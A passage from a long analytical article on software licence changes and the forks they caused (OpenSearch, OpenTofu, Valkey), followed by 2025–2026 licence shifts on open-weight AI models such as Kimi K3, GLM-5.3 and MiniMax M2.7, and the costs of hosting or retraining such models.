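| Who started the fork | Amazon alone | Companies that used Terraform | Existing contributors and their employers |
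| Regular contributors to the fork in its first year | 9, including 7 from Amazon | 31 from 11 organisations | 52 from 13 companies |

*A regular contributor made at least ten commits in the first column and at least five in the other two.*

Older forks that succeeded, such as LibreOffice, were usually backed by people from the original project. OpenSearch and OpenTofu have managed without such people, though neither has been running for as long. Inside knowledge saves time, as Valkey's eight days show, but OpenSearch and OpenTofu suggest that a company with enough reason to pay can buy or develop it.

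### How often a licence change leads to a fork

The three forks are famous partly because they are rare. Foster counted about 18 projects that vendors had moved from open source to more restrictive licences since 2018, and found sustained forks from only three licence changes, those of Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. Elastic's change also produced a second fork, OpenSearch Dashboards, from Kibana, and HashiCorp's produced OpenBao from Vault, which stores passwords and keys. Dividing the three changes by the 18 projects gives a rate of one in six, but counting all five forked projects would give more than one in four.

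*Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026), a more recent study by an independent researcher, followed 105 data and AI software projects from 2018 to May 2026 and recorded 16 changes to source-available licences. It lists four forks, but one of them, Trino, came from a dispute over how the Presto project was run. The other three, OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey, amount to about one fork for every five licence changes.

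Dmitrenko and Foster compiled their lists differently, so Dmitrenko's count of 16 doesn't show a fall from Foster's earlier 18. Relicensing has continued. ScyllaDB, a database company, gave up the AGPL in December 2024, a month after Foster presented her paper, and the catalogue shows no fork of its product. In a March 2026 talk, Foster still listed only three forks caused by relicensing.

Both counts have gaps. Dmitrenko chose projects that were already prominent rather than sampling at random, so small forks of obscure programs would be easy to miss. The paper also describes OpenSearch as having foundation backing within months, but Amazon owned it until 2024.

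Dmitrenko also recorded 13 events in which a vendor narrowed or abandoned the open version without changing its licence, for instance by moving features into a paid product. Such a step can lead to a fork too. Perforce kept the licence of Puppet, a tool for managing servers, but made its development and releases private, and users responded with a fork called OpenVox.

### The condition for a fork

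The pattern makes sense as a business decision. A company that relies on the software has other choices after a licence change. It can accept the new terms, negotiate a commercial licence, stay on the old version or switch to another product. It will pay for a fork only if

E > D + R + M

where E is the extra money it expects to earn by continuing the software under the old licence, compared with its best alternative. D is the cost of the engineers who develop and secure the code, R is the cost of renaming it and removing whatever the old owner still controls, and M is the cost of moving users over. All four run over several years, so a fork can pass the test at the start and fail it later if earnings fall.

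Amazon passed easily because a whole line of business depended on the fork. It had to pay for the renaming, but the new name also helped it settle a lawsuit. Migration was cheap because Amazon ran its customers' clusters itself and kept the new software compatible with the old. The count of seven regular contributors understates D, since it covers only one repository, but even a team several times that size would be a small expense for a company like Amazon.

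The companies behind OpenTofu were much smaller, but each had a large part of its business at stake, and they shared the cost. A company that shares the cost needs to cover only its own part of D and R, although it also has to trust the others to keep paying. For Valkey, D was low from the beginning because Amazon, Alibaba and the rest had already been paying people to work on Redis and could move them to the fork.

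For most users of relicensed software, E is close to zero because they can keep using the product free of charge, as Security Onion did. Many thousands of these users might prefer the old licence, but none would gain enough from it to hire a team. A fork therefore needs at least one company that has money to spend and would be seriously hurt by the new terms.

MongoDB's 2018 licence change started the recent wave but produced no fork. Its last open version was under the AGPL, so a cloud provider that forked it would have had to share its changes with the customers using them. That probably made E smaller than for the Apache-licensed Elasticsearch.

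Bianca Lewis, who runs the OpenSearch Software Foundation, offered a similar explanation in It's FOSS's *OpenSearch Is Done Being Called "the Elasticsearch Fork"*. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Oracle make money from computing power, she said, so they benefit from sharing the cost of the application that runs on it. Elastic makes money from the application, so it has to reserve some features for paying customers. Lewis has an interest in presenting her foundation's model as the sensible one, but Meadows gave much the same account of Amazon's motives.

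The inequality is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. It explains why Amazon forked and most users did not, but it doesn't predict whether a mid-sized company with a moderate stake would have forked. Nobody has published what the companies that forked expected to earn, or what the companies that didn't fork would have lost.

### What the vendors gained and lost

The analyst firm RedMonk found that revenue at four listed companies kept rising at much the same rate after they changed their licences. The companies were MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which sells data-streaming software. If the changes had protected them from competition, their revenue might have grown faster. MongoDB's market value rose enormously after its change, Elastic's rose modestly and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was making a profit at the time.

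RedMonk acknowledged that four companies can prove little. Confluent had changed its licence before it was listed, so there were no earlier accounts to compare. The stock market and each company's other decisions also affected the results. Three of the four were RedMonk's clients, though its conclusion was not favourable to them. The comparison rules out a large, obvious gain, but growth could also have held steady because the licence changes stopped it from slowing. RedMonk had no way of knowing how the companies would have done without the changes.

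*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) examines contributions to Kibana, MongoDB, Terraform and Confluent's Schema Registry for a year before and a year after each project's licence change. It sorts contributors into core, regular and occasional groups and separates vendors' employees from outsiders. Activity mostly held steady or declined a little. Employees made most of the commits both before and after, and outside core contributors did not leave in large numbers. Some core contributors did less, while some inactive people became active again. The paper concludes that a licence change may stall a community's growth.

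The result would have been very different if the study had covered Redis. The four projects it did cover were already run largely by employees, as Elasticsearch was, so there were few outsiders to leave. One year is also a short time in which to detect a drop in newcomers. Together with Foster's work, the study suggests that a vendor that writes nearly all its own code can change the licence without losing many programmers, but one that depends on other companies' staff may lose all of them within weeks.

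Users are harder to count than programmers, so Foster used the stars and copies that projects collect on GitHub as a rough measure of use. He reported that relicensed projects had lost some use to their forks, with larger losses for Terraform and Redis than for Elasticsearch. Banon said that downloads and use of Elasticsearch kept growing, although companies that allowed only open source software had left. Both accounts can be true, because a product can grow while losing some of the users it would otherwise have had.

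### The return to open source

On 29 August 2024, Elastic added the AGPL as a third licence option alongside the SSPL and the Elastic License. In *Elasticsearch Is Open Source. Again!*, Banon (2024) denied that the 2021 change had been a mistake. He wrote that Elastic had known it would lead to a fork under a different name, and that "while it was painful, it worked." Amazon was now fully invested in OpenSearch, he said, customers had mostly stopped confusing the two products, and AWS had named Elastic its partner of the year.

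Whether the licence change worked depends on its purpose. Banon said in the podcast interview that Amazon's right to sell Elasticsearch "was never the issue" and that he had wanted only to end the confusion over the name. By that standard he succeeded, and sooner than he had expected to through the courts. But Elastic had also complained in 2021 that cloud providers were diverting money from development. Amazon still sells a competing service, and Oracle and others now sell services based on the same fork.

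Lewis was more sceptical when It's FOSS interviewed her in 2026. She thought Elastic had closed its code because it was losing large customers and reopened it because it was losing its community. Many people in that community, she said, would answer "thanks, but no thanks." Lewis leads the rival project, but Banon had acknowledged that Elastic had lost some of its most engaged users and wanted them back. He also said that interest in vector databases, which AI applications use to search by meaning, had helped him decide, because he wanted to be able to call Elasticsearch an open source vector database.

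Foster's figures are evidence against a large community having left, at least among programmers. Three regular outside contributors are too few to explain a decision of this size. If Lewis is right, the people Elastic missed were users, especially those choosing software for new AI projects.

Elastic also gave up much less by returning to an open-source licence in 2024 than it would have in 2021. Amazon had spent three years building its own product and was unlikely to abandon it. If Amazon did want to use Elastic's new code, the AGPL would require it to share its modifications, which Apache 2.0 never had. Elastic could call its software open source again without restoring Amazon's old terms. Banon ended his post with "Forever" and "Open Source" on either side of a heart, but Elastic still chooses the licence for each new version.

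Redis followed on 1 May 2025, adding the AGPL with Redis 8 a little over 13 months after giving up the BSD licence. It had more to recover than Elastic because it had lost its outside contributors to Valkey. The change also fell short of what Redis had promised in 2018, since the AGPL places far more requirements on cloud providers than the BSD licence did. InfluxDB, a database for measurements taken over time, went further by returning to permissive licences in January 2025, according to Dmitrenko.

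### OpenSearch and Elasticsearch in 2026

Both products are doing well. OpenSearch released version 3.10 on 18 November 2026, with new features that include tools for tracing what AI agents do (McIntyre, *Explore OpenSearch 3.10*, 2026). LeMagIT reported more than 2.4 billion total downloads as of late October, up from 700 million when Amazon handed the project over (*OpenSearch, ce fork d'Elasticsearch que la Linux Foundation met en avant*, 2026). Lewis wrote in a post for the fork's fifth anniversary that more than 400 organisations were contributing (OpenSearch, 2026). After its first year at the Linux Foundation, OpenSearch reported that it had risen from 70th to 17th among the foundation's projects by contributor activity.

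Most of these figures come from the project itself, and they are generous. Automated systems can download the same software repeatedly, and an organisation counts as a contributor even if it has made only one small correction. The figures also do not show how much of the code Amazon's employees still write, which was the weak point in Foster's data.

Elastic is still growing, with revenue of $478 million in the quarter that ended in July, 15% more than a year earlier (Elastic, 2026). More than 1,800 customers now spend at least $100,000 a year with Elastic, up from 1,550, according to SiliconANGLE. Amazon does not publish separate figures for its OpenSearch service, so outsiders cannot tell how much the fork has earned.

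## Licence changes on open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

A company that trains an open-weight model has much the same problem Elastic had with Amazon. It pays for the training and earns money by selling access to the model, but anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and sell access too. In 2026 several leading developers of such models responded as Elastic had, by restricting what hosting companies could do with them.

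A developer can put stricter terms on its next model, as Elastic did with version 7.11 of Elasticsearch. It can also edit the terms on a model it has already posted, or stop publishing weights and sell only access. Elastic did not take a step like the last one, since anyone could still read Elasticsearch's source code after 2021.

### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI kept its first Kimi model closed. The model attracted little interest, according to the newsletter Interconnected, and Moonshot decided to publish the weights of later models. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under the permissive MIT licence with one added paragraph, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on the same terms in January 2026. Neither licence required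 hosts to pay Moonshot.

Moonshot went much further with Kimi K3, whose weights it published on 27 July 2026. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot kept the display rule and added a condition for businesses that sell Model as a Service. This means selling access to a model the business hosts, for inference (running the model) or fine-tuning (training it further). If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

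Both licences set a revenue threshold of $20 million, but K2's applied to a single month and K3's applies to a full year, so a company with steady sales reaches the K3 threshold at one-twelfth of the size. The K3 clause also counts the whole corporate group's revenue from any source. Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

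Most other users can ignore the clause. Under the licence text in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository, a company of any size that uses the model only internally needs no agreement. Building K3 into a feature of an end-user product and passing requests to a model that someone else hosts do not count as Model as a Service either. Elastic made a similar distinction with its example of the cat-picture website. Moonshot's clause is broader for the hosts it does cover, which need the agreement for "any commercial purpose". A large cloud company that wanted K3 only for its own paid writing assistant would apparently need one too.

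Under the SSPL or the Elastic License, a host that wants to sell the product must in practice ask the owner for separate terms. Moonshot wrote that negotiation into its licence, but did not specify the price or how it would decide whom to approve.

| | SSPL | Elastic License, version 2 | Kimi K3 licence | GLM-5.3 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which hosts it restricts | All | All | Those in groups with revenue above $20 million in twelve months | Those in groups with revenue above $10 billion in twelve months |
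| What such a host must do | Publish the code of the whole service | Obtain a different licence | Sign an agreement with Moonshot | Pass the developer's security review |
| A company that hosts nothing for others | Free to use it | Free to use it, leaving paid features locked | Free to use it, displaying the name in very large products | Free to use it |

Moonshot was more careful than Elastic about terminology. Willison noted that it consistently calls K3 "open weight" rather than open source.

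### Zhipu, Mistral and their smaller models

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, released its models under the plain MIT licence up to GLM-5.2. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 under its own licence on 25 August 2026, four weeks after K3. The new clause, quoted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), follows Moonshot's almost word for word. But the threshold is $10 billion, and a host above it must pass a security review by Zhipu instead of signing a commercial agreement.

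On a simple reading, the threshold is so high that it affects only the very largest cloud companies. Brand and Lambert pointed out that the licence does not define "affiliates", though the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law does define. A small host with a very large shareholder therefore cannot be sure whether the threshold applies to it. The Italian technology firm noze concluded in *GLM-5.3* that the licence works like the MIT licence for any company of normal size. It also thought the clause was enough to take GLM-5.3 outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, because one use requires Zhipu's approval.

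The clause does not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model. noze checked both models' licences on Hugging Face and found Flash under the unmodified MIT licence. Nvidia's *GLM-5.3-Flash* catalogue page also lists the MIT licence, but Nvidia applies its own agreement to copies downloaded from its catalogue. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the larger model. The licence may have had little to do with this, since a smaller model is easier to run.

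The French developer Mistral had already divided its models in this way. According to Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, Mistral released Devstral 2, a coding model, in December 2025 under a "modified MIT" licence that gave no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. This is stricter than Moonshot's clause because it rules out even internal use by a large company. Mistral released the smaller version of Devstral under Apache 2.0.

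### MiniMax M2.7, before and after release

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, has changed its terms with almost every release. In early 2025 its custom licence barred people from using its models to improve other large language models. According to CIW News' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades*, it then released M2 under the MIT licence in October 2025. M2.5 followed in February 2026 under another custom licence. When M2.7 came out that April, some people complained that MiniMax had tightened the licence just before release, while others reported that it had changed it afterwards. Both accounts appear to be right, because they describe different changes.

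MiniMax had apparently first prepared milder terms for M2.7. An early version of the repository had a file called LICENSE-CODE, in which MiniMax (2025) put the code under an MIT licence. On M2.7's Hugging Face discussion page, a user linked to an early version and wrote that its terms had still been in place six hours before the public release. Another user wrote that those terms were in a file called LICENSE-MODEL, which was no longer there. MiniMax had used a file of that name for the M2.5 weights, so it probably started by copying the M2.5 arrangement. A post in *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, also dates the switch to moments before release.

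The licence the public received allowed non-commercial use but required written permission for any commercial use. Commercial use included paid products that relied on the model and any commercial deployment of a fine-tuned version. MiniMax called these terms "modified MIT", a label Moonshot had used for a rule about displaying a product's name.

Users were angry about the label and unsure what they could do with the model. Many wanted to run it on their own machines to write software that might later earn money. Ryan Lee, who handles MiniMax's relations with developers, said this was allowed and free. One user replied that only the licence mattered, since one employee might not have the authority to interpret it. Elastic's users had relied on an assurance like Lee's in 2018.

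MiniMax then changed the terms after release. Lee admitted that the label had been a poor choice and removed it. The blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, reported that the company also added a clause on permitted free uses. The revised text (MiniMax, 2026) expressly allows personal use, including "self-hosted deployment for coding". This wrote Lee's assurance into the licence, but only for individuals, non-profit bodies and researchers. A business that wants its staff to write commercial software with M2.7 still has no clear permission.

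### What people with earlier copies could rely on

MiniMax appears from the history to have tightened M2.7's licence before the public could download the model, so few people, if any, obtained the weights under the milder terms. Anyone who did would have to prove that MiniMax had offered the weights with that licence. The MIT file would not be enough, because it covered only the code. People who downloaded M2.7 on its first day lost nothing when MiniMax later revised the licence, because the new clause only added permissions. One user later asked MiniMax to give M2.7 the more generous licence of its successor, M3.

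Someone unhappy with M2.7's terms could keep using M2.5. MiniMax (2026) had granted a royalty-free right to use, change and redistribute that model. The licence doesn't contain the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable", but it sets no end date and lets MiniMax end the agreement only if the user breaks its terms. The right also ends if the user sues over intellectual property in the model. The licence restricts some uses and sends disputes to arbitration in Singapore.

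MiniMax's older model M2 is a clearer case of a developer making a posted model look less open. By late November 2025, in a change titled *Update LICENSE*, the company had replaced the label "mit" on the model's page with "modified-mit" and linked to a licence on GitHub. The change altered only the label, so MiniMax may have been correcting a mistake. Anyone who downloaded M2 while the page said MIT could argue that the MIT terms applied to their copy, which would also let them pass it on to others. MiniMax could answer that the licence file, not the label, set the terms.

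Elastic's users could more easily tell which terms applied, because each release had its own version number. A model developer can change the licence without changing the weights or the model's name. Hugging Face normally keeps earlier versions of the files, which gives downloaders some evidence of the terms they accepted, but the owner can delete the repository or rewrite its history.

### Developers that withheld their next model

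Meta did more than any other large American company to popularise open-weight language models, starting with Llama in 2023. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, and kept the weights closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the same day that the Muse family would include new open source models. He did not say which ones or when.

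Meta gave a more definite answer on 10 August. According to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), the company released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the larger release would come "in the next few weeks". It came just over nine weeks later, on 15 October, when Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters.

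Meta kept its promise a little late, but it did not return to publishing its best work. It had recently launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as the reasons. OpenAI and Google also keep their most capable models closed while offering weaker ones openly, but neither had led people to expect otherwise, whereas Llama's users had grown used to receiving Meta's main model.

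Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, also alternated between publishing its models' weights and withholding them. Willison recorded in July 2025 that its Qwen models were all under Apache 2.0. Alibaba later offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only as a paid service, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning, and Interconnected described this sort of release as a way to draw users to Alibaba's cloud. By September 2026 Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T, one of its largest models, under a custom licence. The release surprised Brand and Lambert, who thought the model was weaker than others of its size.

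Developers have a fairly good record on narrow promises about models that already exist. Moonshot said it would publish K3's weights by 27 July and did so. Zhipu set a deadline of about 28 August for GLM-5.3 and met it three days early. Elastic's promise of "never" was much harder to keep because it had no end date and covered software not yet written. But a narrow promise gives users less, since it doesn't cover the developer's later models.

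Whether a company releases its next model's weights can depend on the outcome of an internal disagreement. Lee told MiniMax's users that some of his colleagues had not wanted to release M2.7's weights at all, and that the published terms were the best he could get. He warned that a hostile response would make it harder for him to argue for the next release.

### Moves towards permissive licences

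Other developers loosened their terms over the same period. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model under a custom licence, then used the MIT licence for R1, the model that made the company famous in early 2025. Brand and Lambert credit that choice with leading many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 later in the year.

Google and Meta also moved to permissive licences in 2026. Earlier versions of Gemma, Google's open-weight family, had custom terms, as did Llama, whose licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* reported that Meta chose the same licence for Muse Glimmer. Both grants are irrevocable, so people who build on these models have stronger formal rights than users of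 any earlier Llama or Gemma.

MiniMax also retreated from its strictest licence terms. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, the M3 licence requires companies with annual revenue under $20 million to send a single notice before commercial use, while larger companies need permission.

| Developer | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | K2 and K2.5: MIT with a display rule | K3: most hosts need an agreement |
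| Zhipu | Up to GLM-5.2: MIT | GLM-5.3: the largest hosts need a review; GLM-5.3-Flash: MIT |
| MiniMax | M2: MIT | M2.7: no commercial use without permission; M3: permission needed above $20 million in revenue |
| Alibaba | Qwen models of mid-2025: Apache 2.0 | Qwen 3.6-Plus: weights withheld; Qwen3.8-2.4T: custom licence |
| DeepSeek | V3: custom licence | R1: MIT |
| Google | Up to Gemma 3: custom licence | Gemma 4: Apache 2.0 |
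| Meta | Llama: custom licence | Muse Glimmer: Apache 2.0; Muse Wonder: weights withheld |

Brand and Lambert see a divide between Western developers, who are adopting open licences, and the leading Chinese ones, who are becoming more restrictive. Muse Wonder and Mistral's Devstral 2 do not fit this pattern. A model's commercial value seems to affect its licence at least as much as its country of origin does. Muse Glimmer, GLM-5.3-Flash and the small Devstral have permissive licences, but the same companies restrict or withhold their more capable models.

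### Why the terms changed

The most obvious explanation for the licence changes is competition from hosting companies, and Elastic gave the same reason for its 2021 change. Old Zhang's AI Learning described how the Chinese clouds Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud sold cheap subscriptions for coding with open models, which undercut the companies that had trained them. The new clauses fit this explanation well, since Moonshot's and Zhipu's apply almost only to businesses that sell access to models.

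On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies were already selling access to the model on the OpenRouter marketplace. Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 for a million tokens of input and $15 for a million of output (a token is a short piece of text). The agreements may have discouraged discounts, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is expensive to run, so hosts may have had little room to charge less anyway.

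MiniMax gave a different reason. Lee wrote that some hosts had served over-compressed or wrongly configured copies of its models, and that customers had blamed MiniMax for the poor results. Banon had made a similar complaint about Amazon's use of the Elasticsearch name. Several users told Lee that MiniMax should enforce its trademark against bad hosts and leave the copyright licence open. Lee's concern was probably sincere, but it doesn't explain why M2.7's licence also stopped a small company from using a good copy on its own servers.

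Stock market listings could plausibly push companies to restrict their licences, since shareholders want revenue. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot is preparing to. But licence changes only partly match the timing of listings. MiniMax released M2.5 on fairly generous terms a month after it listed, and Zhipu still used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2. Moonshot restricted K3 before listing, and Mistral restricted Devstral 2 without being a listed company. Elastic had been public for more than two years when it changed its licence.

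Limited computing power helps to explain why Moonshot wanted other companies to host its model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that open weights let a developer use computing capacity that other companies have already built. US export controls on advanced chips have limited Chinese companies' capacity, which Chan said made the strategy more attractive to them. The magazine added that the controls do not fully explain the strategy. Elastic could rent servers from any cloud and did not need Amazon to sell its product. Moonshot needed other companies to serve its customers, so it had good reason to ask for a share of their revenue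 instead of shutting them out.

Competition for users better explains why Google and Meta chose Apache 2.0. Computing power cannot explain it, because both companies have a great deal. In April 2025 Willison called Llama's licence a growing liability, because developers had good alternatives and the terms could put them off. A user on MiniMax's discussion page thought Gemma 3's licence had also put developers off and that this had led Google to change course. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after disappointing models.

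Moonshot's history also fits this explanation. It opened its weights when few people used its models and asked for money once K3 was in demand. Only a developer with a sought-after model can risk losing some users over the licence. The exceptions include DeepSeek, which chose the MIT licence for R1, one of the most sought-after models of its time, and Alibaba, which put a custom licence on a model that was behind its rivals.

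### How the hosts responded

Many hosts accepted the new terms quickly. Together AI (2026), an American host, announced a partnership with Moonshot two days after the K3 weights came out. Together AI's customers can fine-tune Kimi models and omit the attribution that the public licence would require. The partnership covers all of Moonshot's future open-weight models, but the announcement does not commit Moonshot to releasing any, a gap similar to one in Elastic's subscription agreement.

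The Chinese firm Chinasoft International also disclosed an agreement with Moonshot, and smaller cloud platforms had reportedly signed agreements too. The software company Ollama obtained a commercial licence for MiniMax's M2.7 before offering the model on its cloud service.

In August Moonshot was still negotiating with the largest cloud providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in Outlook Business' *China’s Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, a host paying 30% would keep $10.50 to cover its costs and profit. The two sides also had to settle who could see the data and how Moonshot would verify how many tokens were sold. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026)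 added that the talks were at an early stage and might come to nothing.

Microsoft's customers could already use K3 by then. In July, TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that the host Fireworks AI was running the model and selling it through Microsoft's platform. K3 similarly reached OpenAI's business customers in September through the host Baseten, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 enters OpenAI’s enterprise Codex channel and billing system* (2026). The K3 licence exempts relaying requests and using the model through hosts that Moonshot has certified, so a large company can offer K3 while a smaller company deals with Moonshot.

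Outsiders cannot easily tell whether some hosts are ignoring the terms, because most agreements are private and hosts below the revenue threshold do not need one. The big clouds, at least, chose to negotiate. They had no equivalent of the Apache-licensed version that Amazon forked, because K3 had no earlier version on open terms. A host that rejected the agreement could fall back only on K2.5, an older and weaker model.

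Signing a contract with Moonshot brings a risk that hosts of earlier Kimi models did not have. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American courts might not let the government ban people from using downloaded weights, which could count as information. Interconnected pointed out that a contract with Moonshot is a business transaction, which Washington can restrict much more easily. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. If he did, American hosts could lose the right to sell K3 even if Moonshot did not change its terms.

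## What a rival can carry on from released weights

A host that rejects Moonshot's terms for K3 can still use an earlier Kimi model such as K2.5, much as Amazon could still use Elasticsearch 7.10. Amazon turned its copy into a product that was still gaining features more than five years later. A host would find it much harder to keep developing a model, because weights are not the form in which the developer built it.

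### Code and weights

Programmers write source code and edit it directly. When Elastic fixed the flaw in its Grok parser, its engineers could find the lines responsible, change them and run tests. Amazon's engineers could do the same with any line of version 7.10. A model's developer also writes the training program and gathers the data, but a long computation then sets the weights. No engineer chose the value of any of K3's 2.8 trillion weights, and engineers usually couldn't explain what a particular weight does.

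The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. Weights partly meet that test, because developers change them. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and the new model, which is the same size, scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese financial exams. But Moonshot also had K3's training data and the results of its own experiments, which outsiders lack.

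Moonshot published a 47-page technical report on K3 and code for three parts of the system, including the sandboxes in which the model practised tasks, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. However, it did not disclose how many chips it used for the main training run, how long they ran or how much text they processed. Such omissions are normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. According to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), that account must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

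| Task | With the code of Elasticsearch 7.10 | With the weights of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | Use ordinary servers | Use at least twelve high-memory accelerators |
| Make it cheaper to run | Rewrite the slow parts | Compress it by storing the numbers less precisely |
| Add an ability | Write a new feature | Fine-tune it or continue its training |
| Reuse it in another product | Copy any part of the code | Distil it by training another model on its answers |
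| Find the cause of a fault | Read the code | Test the model, without access to the training data |
| Correct the fault | Edit the lines responsible | Train the model to behave differently |
| Build it again from the beginning | Compile the source code | Impossible without the data and full training code |

Everything a holder can do with released weights has limits. Compression, for example, can greatly reduce the size of Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) lists files of 2.22 TB at 16 bits per number, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 GB at 4 bits. Moonshot already distributes K3 at about four and a half bits per number, so a host can save less by compressing it further.

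Fine-tuning all of K3 takes far more memory than running it, because the training program has to store several extra values for each weight. Outside companies can still do it. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how Applied Compute rebuilt parts of its training system to handle the model, trained a coding agent on it and began offering the service to customers.

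Continued training on large amounts of new data can weaken abilities a model already has. Amazon warns that companies that do this without the original training data risk weakening basic abilities such as following instructions. Amazon sells a service that lets customers mix their own data with its training data, so it has an interest in stressing the problem.

Distillation does not require the original data, but some licences restrict it. IntuitionLabs found that Tencent forbids using the outputs of its Hunyuan models to improve any other AI model. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Amazon's licence for Ergo does not address such use.

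A rival that has only the released weights cannot correct a flaw in the training data. Suppose K3's training data repeated a false claim about a medicine. Moonshot could remove the claim and train its next model without it. A rival hosting K3 would see only some of the wrong answers. It could train the model to correct those, but it would not know which other answers came from the same material.

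### What it takes to run K3

K3's files take up 1.56 TB, according to Willison, and each accelerator running the model has to hold its share of the weights in its own memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB, so K3 needs at least twelve of them, since eleven hold only 1,551 GB. Twelve would leave only 132 GB for working memory, which stores data about the text in each conversation.

In practice, hosts use more. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on Hugging Face, describes a working installation on two machines with eight H200s each. The weights filled about 103 GB of each accelerator's memory, leaving about 38 GB free. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the hosting company Umans, explains that one machine with eight of the newer B200s is still slightly too small, even though each B200 has more memory. Umans began serving K3 from the public weights on release day, without a partnership with Moonshot.

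Sixteen accelerators are expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for a business. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip. At that price, sixteen would cost between $210,000 and $420,000 for a full year. H200s probably cost more, and a popular service would need many sets of sixteen. But a company could keep a single copy of K3 running for about the cost of an engineer or two.

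### What it would cost to train a successor

Amazon's fork began with seven regular contributors and had 40 Amazon employees by its fourth year. At an illustrative $400,000 a year per engineer for pay and overheads, the smaller team would cost $2.8 million a year and the larger one $16 million.

A competitive model costs much more. *Latest open artifacts (#23)* (Brand and Lambert, August 2026) puts the total effort behind a strong model at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Moonshot's fundraising is on the same scale, with $3.5 billion raised in July 2026 (ChinaTechNews.com, *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, 2026).

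Company accounts give more exact but older figures for computing costs. Denain and Wu used MiniMax's and Zhipu's filings from before they listed in Hong Kong. Over twelve months in 2024 and 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing power for research and development, and Zhipu spent $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. None of these figures includes salaries.

The final training runs for released models took 23% of the computing budget at MiniMax, 12% at Zhipu and 10% at OpenAI. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Reports of very cheap training often leave out this other spending. When news outlets reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official and that research and experiments were a major part of the cost (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported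 USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

These figures can go into the fork condition, E > D + R + M, which requires a company's expected extra earnings to exceed the costs of development, renaming and moving users. Suppose a host could either give Moonshot 30% of its revenue from K3, the most Moonshot was reportedly seeking from the large clouds, or develop its own successor and keep that 30%. The table shows the annual revenue the host would need to cover development costs (D) alone.

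| Who does the development | Yearly cost (D) | Yearly revenue at which 30% covers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seven engineers on a search engine | $2.8 million | $9 million |
| Forty engineers on a search engine | $16 million | $53 million |
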